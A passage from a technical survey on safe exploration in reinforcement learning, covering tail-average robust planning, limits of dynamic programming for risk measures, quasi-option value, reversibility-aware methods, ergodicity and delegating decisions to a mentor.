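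At the bridges with p = 0.8 and α = 0.2, the adversary can multiply the 20% chance of the pit by five, which makes the fall certain and the crossing worth 0. With α = 0.5, it can at most double the chance, to 40%, so the crossing is worth 6. Both figures match the table.

The adversary can raise the probability of a bad model, of bad luck, or of both. If α is 0.1, the total factor is 10, so the adversary could make a bad model four times as likely and then make bad luck under that model up to 2.5 times as likely. A tail average therefore also protects the agent to some extent against a mistaken prior. An agent that is 95% sure of the left bridge and uses a 10% tail average values the untested crossing at 5, which would be its average value if the correct probability were 0.5.

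Rigter and colleagues turn this definition into a game. The agent acts, the adversary adjusts the probabilities of the possible next states, and the next state is drawn at random from them. The program then updates the agent's belief and reduces the adversary's budget by the factor the adversary used. There are too many combinations of state, belief and budget to list, so the program runs 100,000 simulations of the game before the first action and 25,000 before each later one.

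They tested the method on two problems. In a betting game, the agent starts with 10 units of money and can bet up to 10 in each of six rounds. Under its prior, the chance of winning a round averages about 91%, but the prior also allows for a game in which the agent nearly always loses. In the other, a car has to choose between road types with unknown delays. The results are averages over 2,000 runs.

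| What the planner maximizes | Betting: worst 3% | Betting: worst 20% | Betting: mean | Driving: worst 3% | Driving: worst 20% | Driving: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.0 | 17.1 | 59.4 | 5.6 | 21.5 | 50.2 |
| Worst 20% | 0.0 | 20.1 | 46.8 | 18.9 | 27.8 | 38.3 |
| Worst 3% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 23.5 | 25.4 | 29.6 |

The last row shows the downside of caution. In the betting game, the planner that protects its worst 3% hardly bets at all and keeps its 10 units. On the roads, it more than quadruples the average of the worst 3% of journeys but lowers the overall mean by about two fifths. The improvement in the worst 20% is clear for driving, but the evidence is weaker for betting, where the improvement is only about twice the standard error.

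The researchers also tried a planner that maximized the tail average using the mean model. When it optimized for the worst 3% of outcomes in the betting game, its tail average was 0, although it could have secured 10 by not betting. It underestimated the chance of losing repeatedly, for the same reason that an agent using the averaged model predicts it can escape the locked yard.

The tail averages calculated in Rigter and colleagues' game may be too high because of a theoretical problem with the technique behind it. The game extends a 2015 technique for calculating tail averages in ordinary MDPs by adding the adversary's remaining budget to the state. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives a counterexample in which the 2015 technique calculates a tail average of 100 but picks an action whose true tail average is 0. *On the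 Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) attributes this to a gap between the value the technique calculates for a policy and the policy's true tail average. Rigter and colleagues' test results do not depend on the calculated values, because they measured the rewards in simulation.

### Which objectives allow dynamic programming

Robust MDPs with rectangular sets are relatively easy to solve because dynamic programming works for them. In *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026) found that dynamic programming works for almost no other objectives.

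They treat the unknown dynamics as a random draw from a known distribution. Each policy has a mean reward under each possible model, and a risk measure ρ turns the spread of these means into a single score. The average, the worst case, a percentile and the tail average are all risk measures. Dynamic programming works for a policy if its values satisfy

V(s) = ρ( R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ),

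where a is the action the policy takes in s and ρ applies to the randomness in T. A similar equation must hold for the best policy.

The theorem requires the equation to hold for every finite problem in which the dynamics of different states are independent and any mixture of two possible dynamics is also possible. The risk measure may depend only on how probable each result is, not on which model produces it. It must not give every plan the same score, and it must never score a plan lower for having higher rewards. Under these conditions, the possibilities are as follows.

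| Objective | Fixed dynamics | Redrawn dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case (robust) | Works | Works |
| Best case (optimistic) | Works | Works |
| Average (risk-neutral) | Fails | Works |
| Any other, including percentiles and tail averages | Fails | Fails |

If the designer requires a form of continuity instead of the condition about higher rewards, only the average with redrawn dynamics remains.

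Benyamine and colleagues illustrate how the average fails with a process that gives a reward of 1 per step until it ends. It continues after each step with a fixed probability, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. With γ at 0.5, its true average value is 2 ln 2, or about 1.386. Substituting this into the right-hand side of the equation gives 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 1.386, or about 1.347, so the two sides are not equal. A process that has survived one step probably has a high chance of surviving the next, but an equation that uses only the current state cannot account for that evidence.

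The tail average fails for another reason. Any measure that works must give two independent gambles together the sum of their separate scores. Suppose each gamble pays 10 with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise. Each has a 20% tail average of 0. Together they pay nothing only 4% of the time and 10 another 32% of the time, so the worst 20% of combined outcomes average

(0.04 × 0 + 0.16 × 10) / 0.2 = 8.

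A calculation that scored each gamble separately would miss the fact that bad luck in one seldom coincides with bad luck in the other.

The measure must also scale with the rewards, because discounting multiplies later ones by γ. This rules out the entropic risk measure, which averages exponentials so that low results count for more. At one common setting, its value is 0.38 for an even chance of 0 or 1, but 0.69 for an even chance of 0 or 10, where scaling would require 3.8. The proof combines the two requirements with an earlier theorem that every measure with the additive property is a mixture of entropic ones. The scaling requirement leaves only the worst case, the average and the best case as possible ingredients, and a final step rules out mixtures of them.

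Percentiles and tail averages can still be reasonable objectives despite this result, but a designer who wants one of them cannot plan with a single number per state. The result also explains why, two decades after Iyengar's work, nobody has found another objective of this kind that is as easy to use.

### Other ways to compute a cautious plan

One approach is to add information to the state. The Bayes-adaptive Bellman equation adds the agent's belief, which lets it average over the possible dynamics even though the true dynamics are fixed. Rigter and colleagues also add the adversary's budget. Adding information makes the problem much larger, and the counterexample to the 2015 technique shows that the information has to be of the right kind.

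A designer can also apply the risk measure again at every step, which is called nested risk. Han, He and Liu (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, use two measures at each step, an inner one for chance outcomes and an outer one for uncertainty about the dynamics. In their example, a policymaker wants to raise the income of the poorest 5% but is unsure how incomes are distributed. The inner measure is the average income of the poorest 5%, and the outer one averages this figure over the worst half of the plausible distributions.

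Nested risk has a Bellman equation, but its results are harder to interpret. Suppose an agent takes two of the gambles described above, one after the other. Each has a 20% tail average of 0, so the nested tail average of the pair is also 0, while the tail average of their total is 8. Over a long plan, a designer who specifies moderate caution at each step may therefore make the agent extremely cautious overall.

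A third approach improves the policy directly through small adjustments, without using a Bellman equation. Wang, Lin and Zhou (2025), in *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions*, show how to estimate which adjustments will help for a broad family of risk measures that includes the tail average. In general, the method is guaranteed only to approach a policy that no small adjustment would improve, which may not be the best one. Rigter and colleagues tested an earlier method of this type. It did slightly better than theirs on the worst 3% of car journeys, but its tail average in the betting game was only 2.9, whereas never betting would have given 10.

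### Caution that changes as data arrive

An agent that is cautious because it knows little has less reason for caution once it has learned more. Song, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs*, build this into a form of nested risk. For each action, the agent's belief gives a range of estimates for how good the next state will be on average, and the agent uses a chosen quantile of this range. A quantile below 0.5 makes it pessimistic about actions it knows little about, and one above 0.5 makes it optimistic about them.

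For a large number n of observations of an action, this shifts the estimate by an average of about

z · σ / √n,

where σ measures how much the value of the next state varies and z depends on the quantile. At the 0.1 quantile, z is −1.28. If σ is 5, the agent marks the action down by 0.64 after 100 observations and by 0.13 after 2,500. Even with a fixed quantile, then, caution fades as data arrive. The difficulty is that a cautious agent may never take the action, so the data may never arrive.

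Song and colleagues therefore let the quantile rise over time. At the k-th update of the policy, the quantile for an action in a given state is

the larger of 1 − δ · r · ln(2k)/√k and a fixed minimum.

Here δ is a setting, and r is the number of times the agent has tried the action in that state, divided by the average for all states and actions. With δ at 1 and a minimum of 0.2, the quantile for an action tried an average number of times is 0.2 at the 10th update, 0.47 at the 100th and 0.76 at the 1,000th. For an action tried only a tenth as often, it is already about 0.95 at the 100th update.

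The researchers compared this schedule with fixed quantiles and with an agent that repeatedly draws one model from its belief. In one test, RiverSwim, the agent can collect a tiny reward where it starts or swim against a current to reach a large one. An agent with a fixed quantile of 0.1 stayed near the start. On a longer river, agents with fixed quantiles of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 all stayed near the start, and their regret grew roughly in proportion to time. The agent with the rising quantile reached the far end and had lower regret than the agent that drew models from its belief.

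The other test was a frozen lake with a shortcut that usually led into a hole. Some caution helped here, as a quantile of 0.3 generally gave lower regret than 0.5, but 0.1 could be worse than 0.3. The agent with the rising quantile again did better than the one that drew models at random.

An agent that fell into a hole on this lake had a 0.2 probability of climbing out at each step, so a fall delayed it by about five steps on average. No setback in either test was permanent. Song and colleagues also prove that regret grows roughly with the square root of time, but the proof gives little protection against traps. It averages over a prior under which every action has some chance of leading to every state, so a trap has probability zero. It also measures regret from whatever state the agent has reached. At the river without a test, the schedule would make the agent increasingly optimistic about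 the bridges it had not tried, until it walked onto one. Song and colleagues distinguish their work from research on avoiding inherently dangerous actions.

### The charge of excessive caution

Many researchers complain that worst-case planning is too cautious. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* argues that it can sacrifice performance in the vast majority of cases to improve the result in a very unlikely one. Han and colleagues make the same complaint, and Zouitine and colleagues add that large uncertainty sets and rectangularity make worst-case planning even more cautious.

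These causes call for different remedies, as the bridge example shows. If the agent refuses a good test because the bridges might switch afterwards, its model of the problem is wrong. An agent that plans for the worst case with fixed dynamics runs the test and gets 9, which is more than the expected value of crossing untested at p = 0.8. A cautious agent that knows the dynamics are fixed has more reason to test than one that considers only average outcomes.

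Now suppose the list also includes a far-fetched model, with a probability of one in a thousand, in which the test destroys the agent. Testing then has a worst case of −1, so a worst-case planner stays home for 6, although testing has a mean of 8.99. A planner that uses a 5% tail average still values testing at 8.8 and goes ahead. Tail averages are therefore a better choice when the designer has usable probabilities. If the probability of one in a thousand is itself a guess, the tail average protects the agent only if the true probability is at most 20 times higher.

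The case for caution is strongest when a single bad outcome matters more than the average. The same thesis argues that knowing a self-driving car typically avoids crashes would do little to reassure passengers and regulators. They would be more reassured to know that its designers had made it act conservatively even in unlikely situations, at the expense of speed or versatility. Its other example is an aggressive medical treatment that works best for most patients but seriously harms a few. A doctor might prefer a milder treatment with slightly worse results for the majority. The thesis suggests it might be better still to let each patient decide, since people differ in how much average benefit they would give up to avoid a small chance of serious harm.

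## Exploring while keeping a way back

An agent can also lower its risk by starting with actions it can undo and leaving permanent ones for later. That way, it may learn what it needs to know before a mistake becomes final. Moldovan and Abbeel point out that people do this naturally. Someone learning to fly a model helicopter lifts it just off the ground, puts it back down and repeats this a few times, staying low enough that it would land safely if they shut it off.

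### What it is worth to keep a choice open

In the 1970s, economists studying wild land that cannot be restored once developed worked out how to value keeping a choice open. Arrow and Fisher called this value quasi-option value in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Henry examined the same problem in *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974), using plans for a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests.

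Suppose a planner has to decide whether to clear a forest for farming. Farmland is worth 5 in each of two periods. The standing forest is worth 4 in the first period. In the second, it is worth 12 if a plant that grows there proves useful, which has probability 0.3, and 1 otherwise. By the start of the second period, the planner will know whether the plant is useful, but cannot undo the clearing.

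| Plan | First period | Second period, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the forest now | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Keep it in both periods | 4 | 4.3 | 8.3 |
| Keep it now, clear it later whatever happens | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Keep it now, decide after learning its value | 4 | 7.1 | 11.1 |

A planner who replaces the forest's uncertain value with its average of 4.3 considers only the first three plans, and clears the forest now. The fourth plan is better because the planner keeps the forest if it proves valuable and clears it otherwise. Let F be the forest's value in the second period and D the farmland's. Then

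quasi-option value = E[max(F, D)] − max(E[F], E[D]) = 7.1 − 5 = 2.1.

This value is never negative, because a planner who learns more can still make the same choice as before. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, adds that the value does not depend on a dislike of risk, and shows that it has the same form as the value of an option to postpone an investment, which economists had studied separately.

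A permanent decision can still be the right one. Keeping the forest loses the planner 1 in the first period, which is less than 2.1. If farmland were worth 8 in that period instead of 5, keeping the forest would lose 4, which is more than 2.1, so the planner should clear it at once.

Researchers use the term "quasi-option value" in different ways. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, favors measuring how much the chance to wait improves on the best immediate commitment, which is 11.1 − 10 = 1.1 in the example. The 2.1 figure is the value of the information if the forest is still standing. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, describe quasi-option value as a correction for the error of using averages too early. A planner who has compared all four plans has already accounted for it.

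The correction can be large or small. In *Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1989) worked through a partly hypothetical case about a wild relative of maize found only in a remote part of Mexico. They put the expected future benefits of developing its habitat at $3.111 billion and those of preserving it at $0.763 billion. The value of keeping the choice open was $0.328 billion, so development made sense only if its immediate benefits exceeded those of preservation by more than this amount. In a study of Costa Rican forests that the OECD chapter cites, quasi-option value mattered much less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how to count the forests' benefits to the rest of the world.

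### Learning by waiting and learning by acting

The planner in the forest example learns by waiting. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning, because the information arrives whether or not anyone clears land. Under dependent learning, the planner learns only by developing. For example, an oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to learn whether there is enough oil under the seabed.

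If the planner can learn the forest's value only by clearing some of it, keeping the whole forest in the first period is worth at most 9, so clearing it all for 10 is better. But clearing a small part may be enough. Suppose that clearing a tenth of the forest reveals the value of the rest, and that all benefits are in proportion to area. That plan is worth

0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 11.1 = 10.99.

If the planner had to clear nine tenths of the forest to learn anything, the plan would be worth only 10.11. Fisher and Hanemann conclude that the best amount of development depends on how much the planner can learn from developing a little.

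They think independent learning often describes environmental decisions better, because biologists can study a forest without cutting it down. An agent exploring an unknown system is more often like the oil company, which has to act in order to learn. If it faced the two bridges with no test available, it could stay home for years and learn nothing. It needs a first step that reveals a lot while leaving most of its options open.

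### A required chance of getting home

Moldovan and Abbeel let an agent explore only if it keeps a high enough chance of getting home. To define this chance, they suppose that someone recalls the agent at a random time T. The recall comes with probability 1 − γ at each step, so if γ is 0.99 the agent explores for about 100 steps on average. Its exploration policy π_out is δ-safe if there is a return policy π_back for which

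Σ_m b(m) · Pr_m(home | π_out until T, then π_back) ≥ δ.

Here Pr_m is the probability if model m is true, and δ is a number the designer chooses, such as 0.98. The same return policy has to work for every model. Moldovan and Abbeel do not require certainty because in most environments there is a small chance that an unlucky sequence of events will break the system.

Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard. The proof turns a 3-SAT problem into a route home blocked by one wall for each clause. Each wall has three gates, one for each variable in the clause, and a gate opens only if its variable has the value the clause needs. The agent has a chance of getting home only if some set of values opens a gate in every wall. A fast way to tell whether it has a chance would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

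#### A stricter condition that is easier to check

To avoid this difficulty, Moldovan and Abbeel return to the averaged model, which made the locked yard look escapable, and correct it. Whenever the agent relies on an action whose effect it is unsure of, they add a negative number to its estimated chance of success:

σ(s, a) = Σ_s′ E[ min(0, T(s′ | s, a) − T̄(s′ | s, a)) ].

E is the average over the agent's belief, and T̄ is the averaged dynamics. If an action has the same dynamics in every model, its correction is zero. If an action either always works or never works, and the agent believes with probability q that it works, the correction is −2q(1 − q).

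At the locked gate, an agent that keeps pushing incurs this correction with every push. Its corrected chance v of getting out satisfies

v = q + (1 − q)v − 2q(1 − q),

which gives v = 2q − 1.

| Probability that the gate can open | Chance of getting out, averaged model | True chance | Corrected chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.98 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

In this example, the correction doubles the estimated risk of getting stuck. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that the corrected chance of being able to return is never higher than the true one, so a policy that meets the stricter condition is also safe by the original definition. However, the agent will also reject some safe policies. In Moldovan and Abbeel's experiments, half the correction would have been enough.

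The algorithm has two steps. It first finds the return policy with the best corrected chance of getting home, which is an ordinary MDP problem. This gives every state s a return score v(s). It then finds the exploration policy that promises to reveal the most, subject to the condition

E[ Σ_t γᵗ ( (1 − γ) · v(s_t) + γ · σ(s_t, a_t) ) ] ≥ δ.

The v(s_t) term is the average return score at the moment of recall, and the σ term allows for uncertainty about where the exploration will lead. Linear programming, a standard optimization method, can solve both steps efficiently. After each move, the agent updates its belief, treats its current position as its new home and plans again.

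#### Results on Mars

In the Mars simulation, the rover moved for 15,000 steps over a grid of 50 by 100 squares, each 20 metres across. Moldovan and Abbeel measured success by how much the rover reduced the entropy, or overall uncertainty, of its height map.

| Required chance of return (δ) | Reduction in uncertainty | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
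| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |

The rover with no safety requirement got stuck in the crater and learned the least. A moderate requirement kept the rover moving, and a looser one let it go to more places. Moldovan and Abbeel give only one result for each level, so the table does not show how often a rover would be lost if it needed only a 70% chance of return. They also compared explorers on many randomly generated grids, where the safety requirement again increased the share of the map that the agent uncovered.

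### Growing a safe area

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) studies an agent that knows where each action leads but not which states are safe. Each state has a safety value, such as the strength of the ice there, and the agent must avoid states whose value is below a threshold h. The agent starts in a small area that it knows to be safe and takes measurements as it explores.

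To judge places it has not visited, the agent assumes that nearby places are alike. More exactly, it assumes that the safety value changes by at most L per unit of distance. If the value at a known state s′ is at least l(s′), then another state s at distance d(s, s′) is safe whenever

l(s′) − L · d(s, s′) ≥ h.

Suppose the ice must hold 50 kg. The agent knows the ice can hold at least 80 kg at one spot and that its strength changes by at most 10 kg per metre. All the ice within 3 metres of that spot is then safe.

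The figure l(s′) comes from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that uses measurements to estimate values at other places, with a margin of error for each. As the agent takes more measurements, the margins shrink and the area it can classify as safe grows.

The SafeMDP algorithm allows the agent to enter a new state only if the state is safe, the agent can reach it in one step from the area it may already visit, and a safe route leads back. The agent then looks for places where a good measurement could enlarge the safe area. It follows the shortest safe path to the one it is least sure about, measures there and starts again.

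Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with a probability the designer can choose, the agent never enters an unsafe state. With the same probability, it finds everything it can safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy, after a finite number of measurements. It needs more measurements when neighbouring places are less alike.

The researchers tested SafeMDP on a simulated 120-by-70-metre area of Mars, divided into 1-metre squares. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but the program treated anything above 25 degrees as unsafe. The area included a hill the rover could not climb and a crater it could not leave. Each version ran for 525 rounds or until it tried something unsafe.

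| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| SafeMDP | Explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach |
| No check for a way back | Soon reached a state with no safe path to its next target |
| No safety check | Crossed the crater's edge and tried an unsafe move |
| Random moves | Tried an unsafe move after some exploration |
| Both checks, but no preference for places that could enlarge the safe area | Stayed safe but explored only a small part |

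A rover that checked only for safe ground could still end up somewhere with no safe way out. When a rover checked only for a way back, it used a model of Mars as flat, so every state in the model was reachable.

In the test, Turchetta and colleagues used narrower margins of error than their theorem requires for its full guarantee, because the wider ones make the rover very cautious. They aimed to keep each round safe, as they note Moldovan and Abbeel also did. A guarantee for each round is much weaker than one for the whole journey, because small risks add up over many rounds.

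### Learning which actions can be undone

The methods described so far require the designer to supply either a belief about the terrain or a safe area and a rule for extending it. An agent can also try to learn from experience which actions are reversible. In *There Is No Turning Back* (2021), Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues proposed a way to do this without human labels. They train a neural network to put pairs of recorded events in chronological order. If two events always occur in the same order, the change between them is probably irreversible.

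The underlying measure is how often one state comes after another, among recordings in which both appear within a fixed period. Suppose 200 pairs of observations each include a door open and the same door closed, and the closed state comes second in 103 of them. The share is about 0.5, so people probably open and close the door freely. If a glass is whole in one observation and broken in the other, the broken state always comes second, so the share is 1.

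Google Research's *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* reports that guiding agents towards reversible actions improved their performance on several tasks. One was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box pushed into a corner is stuck there. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) uses a classifier related to Google's to estimate whether the agent's current state is already irreversible.

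A measure of this kind depends on how the agent has behaved. If a robot always leaves a room by the same door and never comes back through it, its recordings will make the door look one-way. Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025) raise this objection in *Learning to Undo*. They add that the method uses a fixed time window, so it can miss a return that takes longer, and that it cannot reverse a harmful action already taken. The opposite error, mistaking a permanent change for a reversible one, is more dangerous. An agent could make this error if, for example, it has never seen a glass break and so has no evidence that breaking is permanent.

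#### Rollback

Sorstkins and colleagues use a simpler measure, Φ(s, a), which estimates how often the agent gets back to state s within K steps after taking action a there. They subtract a penalty for actions that the agent seldom manages to reverse:

adjusted reward = reward − λ(1 − Φ(s, a)).

They also add a rollback, which returns the agent to its previous state if the result of an action looks much worse than predicted. They add both features to Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how good each action is in each state.

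They tested the result on two small games, with 100,000 episodes for each version. CliffWalking has 48 states on a 4-by-12 grid, and an agent that steps off the cliff loses 100 points and returns to the start. Taxi has 500 states, and the agent loses 10 points whenever it tries to pick up or drop off a passenger in the wrong place.

| Method | CliffWalking: falls per episode | CliffWalking: average reward | Taxi: illegal actions per episode | Taxi: average reward |
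|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Q-learning | 2.209 | −400 | 110.2 | −1,653 |
| Reversibility penalty only | 2.378 | −428 | 111.8 | −1,686 |
| Rollback only | 0.004 | −175 | 0.03 | −552 |
| Full method | 0.004 | −180 | 0.07 | −567 |

Rollback accounts for all the improvement. The reversibility penalty made the results slightly worse on its own, and adding it to rollback did not help. In Taxi, the full method used rollback about 111 times per episode, almost exactly as often as plain Q-learning made illegal moves. This suggests that the agent kept attempting nearly as many illegal moves and that the program cancelled them before they counted.

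Rollback is useful where someone can restore an earlier state, as in a simulation or a database with backups. Sorstkins and colleagues acknowledge that this can be difficult in a physical system. Like an automatic reset after each episode, rollback removes traps instead of helping the agent avoid them.

The best settings also depended on how dangerous the game was. In CliffWalking, the agent did best when it started by assuming that it could reverse almost nothing, with Φ between 0 and 0.1. In Taxi, the best starting values were between 0.8 and 0.9. A designer who does not know which kind of environment the agent will face cannot choose good settings in advance.

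### Many agents or one long life

A small risk of permanent loss matters more the longer an agent has to operate. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps but goes through a crowd, where someone destroys the robot on one trip in a hundred. The safe route takes 20 steps. On a working robot's next trip, the direct route earns an average of 0.99 × 90, or about 89 points, and the safe route earns 80.

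A robot that always takes the direct route earns at most 8,910 points on average over its lifetime, however many deliveries are waiting. If it always takes the safe route, it passes that total on its 112th trip.

Baumann and colleagues call rewards ergodic if the average over many agents at one time equals one agent's average over a very long time. Moldovan and Abbeel call an environment ergodic if every state can be reached from every other state. The two meanings are related because a trap, such as the robot's destruction, can make the two averages differ.

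A planner can deal with the delivery robot by adding up its expected rewards over a long enough period. In another of Baumann and colleagues' examples, this doesn't help. An agent starts with 100 units of money and stakes everything on each toss of a coin, gaining 50% if it wins and losing 40% if it loses. Its expected wealth grows by 5% per round, to about 13,150 after 100 rounds. But one win and one loss together multiply its wealth by

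1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9,

so after 50 wins and 50 losses it has only about 0.5 left. A few very lucky agents account for most of the average. If the agent staked only a quarter of its money each time, the same wins and losses would leave it with about 186.

The gambler is never strictly in a trap, since a long enough run of wins would restore its wealth, but this is of little use if such a run is extremely unlikely. Someone who values every unit of money equally could still defend betting everything, so the example is as much an objection to valuing money that way as to using averages.

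Baumann and colleagues review three remedies: transforming the rewards, including the long-run growth rate in the objective, and training the agent on many rounds in a row. All three did better than standard training in the coin game. Researchers have so far applied them only to fairly simple tasks, such as landing a simulated spacecraft, and nobody has a good measure of how far an ordinary benchmark departs from ergodicity.

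### The limits of reversibility

An agent needs somewhere safe to begin. For SafeMDP, a single state is enough if the agent knows that the state is safe and that some action leads back to it. Kosoy's agent has no such state, because either of its first two actions may be fatal.

The agent also needs evidence about places it has not visited. Moldovan and Abbeel's rover can measure the height of the ground from a distance, and SafeMDP's agent assumes that neighbouring places are alike. Suppose a warm spring has weakened the ice, so that it bears 80 kg in one place and only 20 kg a metre away. An agent that assumes this limit changes by at most 10 kg per metre will fall through. Turchetta and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can guarantee safety without some prior knowledge of this sort.

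An agent can do serious harm and still be able to return to where it started. A drone that hits a pedestrian may be able to fly back undamaged, and by Moldovan and Abbeel's definition its flight was safe. The designer could add the pedestrian's condition to the state, so that the drone counts as having returned only if everyone is as well as before. But the more the state includes, the fewer actions the agent can undo. Every flight takes time and uses some of the battery, so if the state included everything, no action would be reversible, and the designer therefore has to decide which changes matter. Moldovan and Abbeel's method can also limit the chance of leaving a set of approved states and actions, but someone has to know which ones to approve.

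Doing nothing may also have irreversible effects. In the OECD chapter's example of climate policy, waiting for better science avoids sunk costs but allows irreversible warming. Similarly, a drone that hovers to gather more information may use up the power it needs to get home.

A strict safety requirement can prevent exploration altogether. With δ at 1, the rover in Moldovan and Abbeel's Mars simulation could not explore safely at all. In the small landscape where a step east was safe with probability 0.8, an agent with δ at 1 did not take the step, although there was much more to discover in that direction. The correction term makes this outcome more common. It raised the estimated risk of that step from 0.2 to 0.4, so the designer would have to lower δ to about 0.6 for the agent to take it.

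Finally, many useful actions are permanent. A surgeon cannot put back an organ after removing it, but the operation may save the patient's life. Calculating quasi-option value allows for this by weighing the loss of later choices against the benefits of acting now, but a fixed δ does not account for the benefits. Suppose an agent at the two bridges cannot test them, is 80% sure the left bridge is sound and could return by it if it is. With δ at 0.9, the agent does not cross, whether reaching the far bank is worth 10 or 10,000.

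## Asking someone who knows the system

An agent that can ask a mentor which action to take can learn about a dangerous action without trying it. One question is enough in Kosoy's pair of environments, where the agent cannot tell on its own which first action is safe and which is fatal. If the mentor never takes fatal actions, the action it takes is safe and the agent can keep repeating it.

The agent learns from the mentor in two ways. It sees what the chosen action does, as it would if it had acted alone. It also learns from the mentor's choice, because someone who knows a chemical plant would not have opened the wrong valve. Unlike the agent that asks an expert about missing preconditions, this agent does not need an explanation of how the system works.

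The mentor does not have to recognise every danger either. Cohen and colleagues think that having a person watch the agent and block dangerous actions is better than using a mentor if the person can spot the danger in time, because it interferes less. But people avoid many dangerous sequences of actions only because they would never think of them, and they might not see the danger if a machine tried one.

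A mentor's time is valuable, so the agent should ask less and less as it learns. The hard part is deciding when to ask.

### Delegating when an action might be unsafe

In Kosoy's method, delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can hand any decision to a mentor, whom Kosoy calls an advisor. The agent starts with N equally likely hypotheses, each combining a possible model with an account of how the mentor would behave if that model were true. It then proceeds as follows.

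1. At the start of each interval of T steps, it draws one hypothesis at random from its belief.
2. It finds the best policy for that hypothesis and looks up the policy's action for the current state.
3. It checks this action against every hypothesis it has not discarded. If the mentor would never take the action here under one of them, the agent delegates and the mentor acts instead. Otherwise the agent takes the action itself.
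4. It updates its belief using the new state and, if it delegated, the mentor's choice.
5. It discards every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.

If the agent discards the hypothesis it is following, then for the rest of the interval it takes any action that passes the check in step 3, and delegates if no action passes.

The mentor must never take an action that reduces the reward available in the long run, which rules out entering a trap. In every state, it must also have a probability greater than ε of taking an action that is best in the long run. Kosoy calls a mentor that meets both conditions ε-sane. According to *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, an earlier version of the theory also required the mentor to choose the best action more often than any other. The paper drops this requirement for agents that can observe their own rewards.

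An ε-sane mentor can be safe but not very good. Suppose that each day the agent at the river can make a return trip worth 10 or stay home for 6. It can't test the bridges and thinks each is equally likely to be the sound one. The mentor knows which bridge is sound but crosses on only one day in ten. Whichever bridge the agent wants to try, the mentor would never use it under one of the agent's hypotheses, so the agent delegates. On average the mentor stays home nine times before crossing, so the agent loses 9 × 4 = 36. Once the mentor crosses, the agent knows which bridge is sound and crosses every day. An agent that always delegated would lose an average of 3.6 a day forever.

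#### How often the agent delegates

Each delegation tells the agent something. It delegates only when its remaining hypotheses disagree about whether the mentor would ever take an action, or when it knows of no action that is certainly safe. Seeing what the mentor does therefore reduces its uncertainty by an amount at least proportional to ηε. The uncertainty starts at ln N, so the expected number of delegations is at most proportional to

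ln N / (η · ε).

The agent discards unlikely hypotheses because, if it kept them all, a one-in-a-billion chance that an action was unsafe would be enough to make it delegate. But this creates a small risk of disaster, since the agent may discard the true hypothesis by mistake. The probability of that mistake is at most η(N − 1). With ten hypotheses (N = 10) and η = 0.001, the limit is 0.9%. Reducing η to 0.0001 would lower the limit to 0.09% but allow ten times as many delegations.

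Let h be the agent's horizon, 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps that matter to its total reward. Kosoy proves that, with η and T chosen to suit h, total regret grows no faster than h^(3/4) and the number of delegations grows roughly as h^(1/4). Making the horizon 10,000 times longer therefore divides the bound on the average loss per step by ten and requires about ten times as many delegations. Kosoy measures regret against the best policy, not the mentor's, so the agent eventually does almost as well as possible even if its mentor does not.

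Doubling the number of hypotheses, N, multiplies the bound on regret by about 2.8, and the horizon would have to be about 64 times longer to make up for it. The proof covers only a finite number of states, and the designer has to choose the horizon in advance.

### Deferring when there is more to learn

Cohen and colleagues designed their agent, Mentee, for the same very wide class of environments as their theorem about curiosity. In these environments the agent may never see the same state twice, so Mentee can't rely on first observing what the mentor does in each state. Instead, it has one belief about the environment and another about the mentor's policy, and it is more likely to defer to the mentor when it expects to learn more about either. Otherwise, it follows the policy with the highest expected reward according to its belief about the environment.

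The probability that Mentee defers at a given step is

Σ_m Σ_k 1/(m²(m + 1)) · min(1, c · I(m, k)/m),

where m runs over all whole numbers from 1, k runs from 0 to m − 1, and c is a constant that the designer chooses. I(m, k) is the amount of information that Mentee expected, k steps ago, to gain by following the mentor for m steps. The formula includes long periods because some lessons take many steps. A mentor who walks twenty steps to a hidden door teaches the agent nothing if it stops following after ten. Because the formula also looks back over recent steps, a promising period of mentoring continues to make deferral more likely after it has begun, which gives the agent a chance to complete it.

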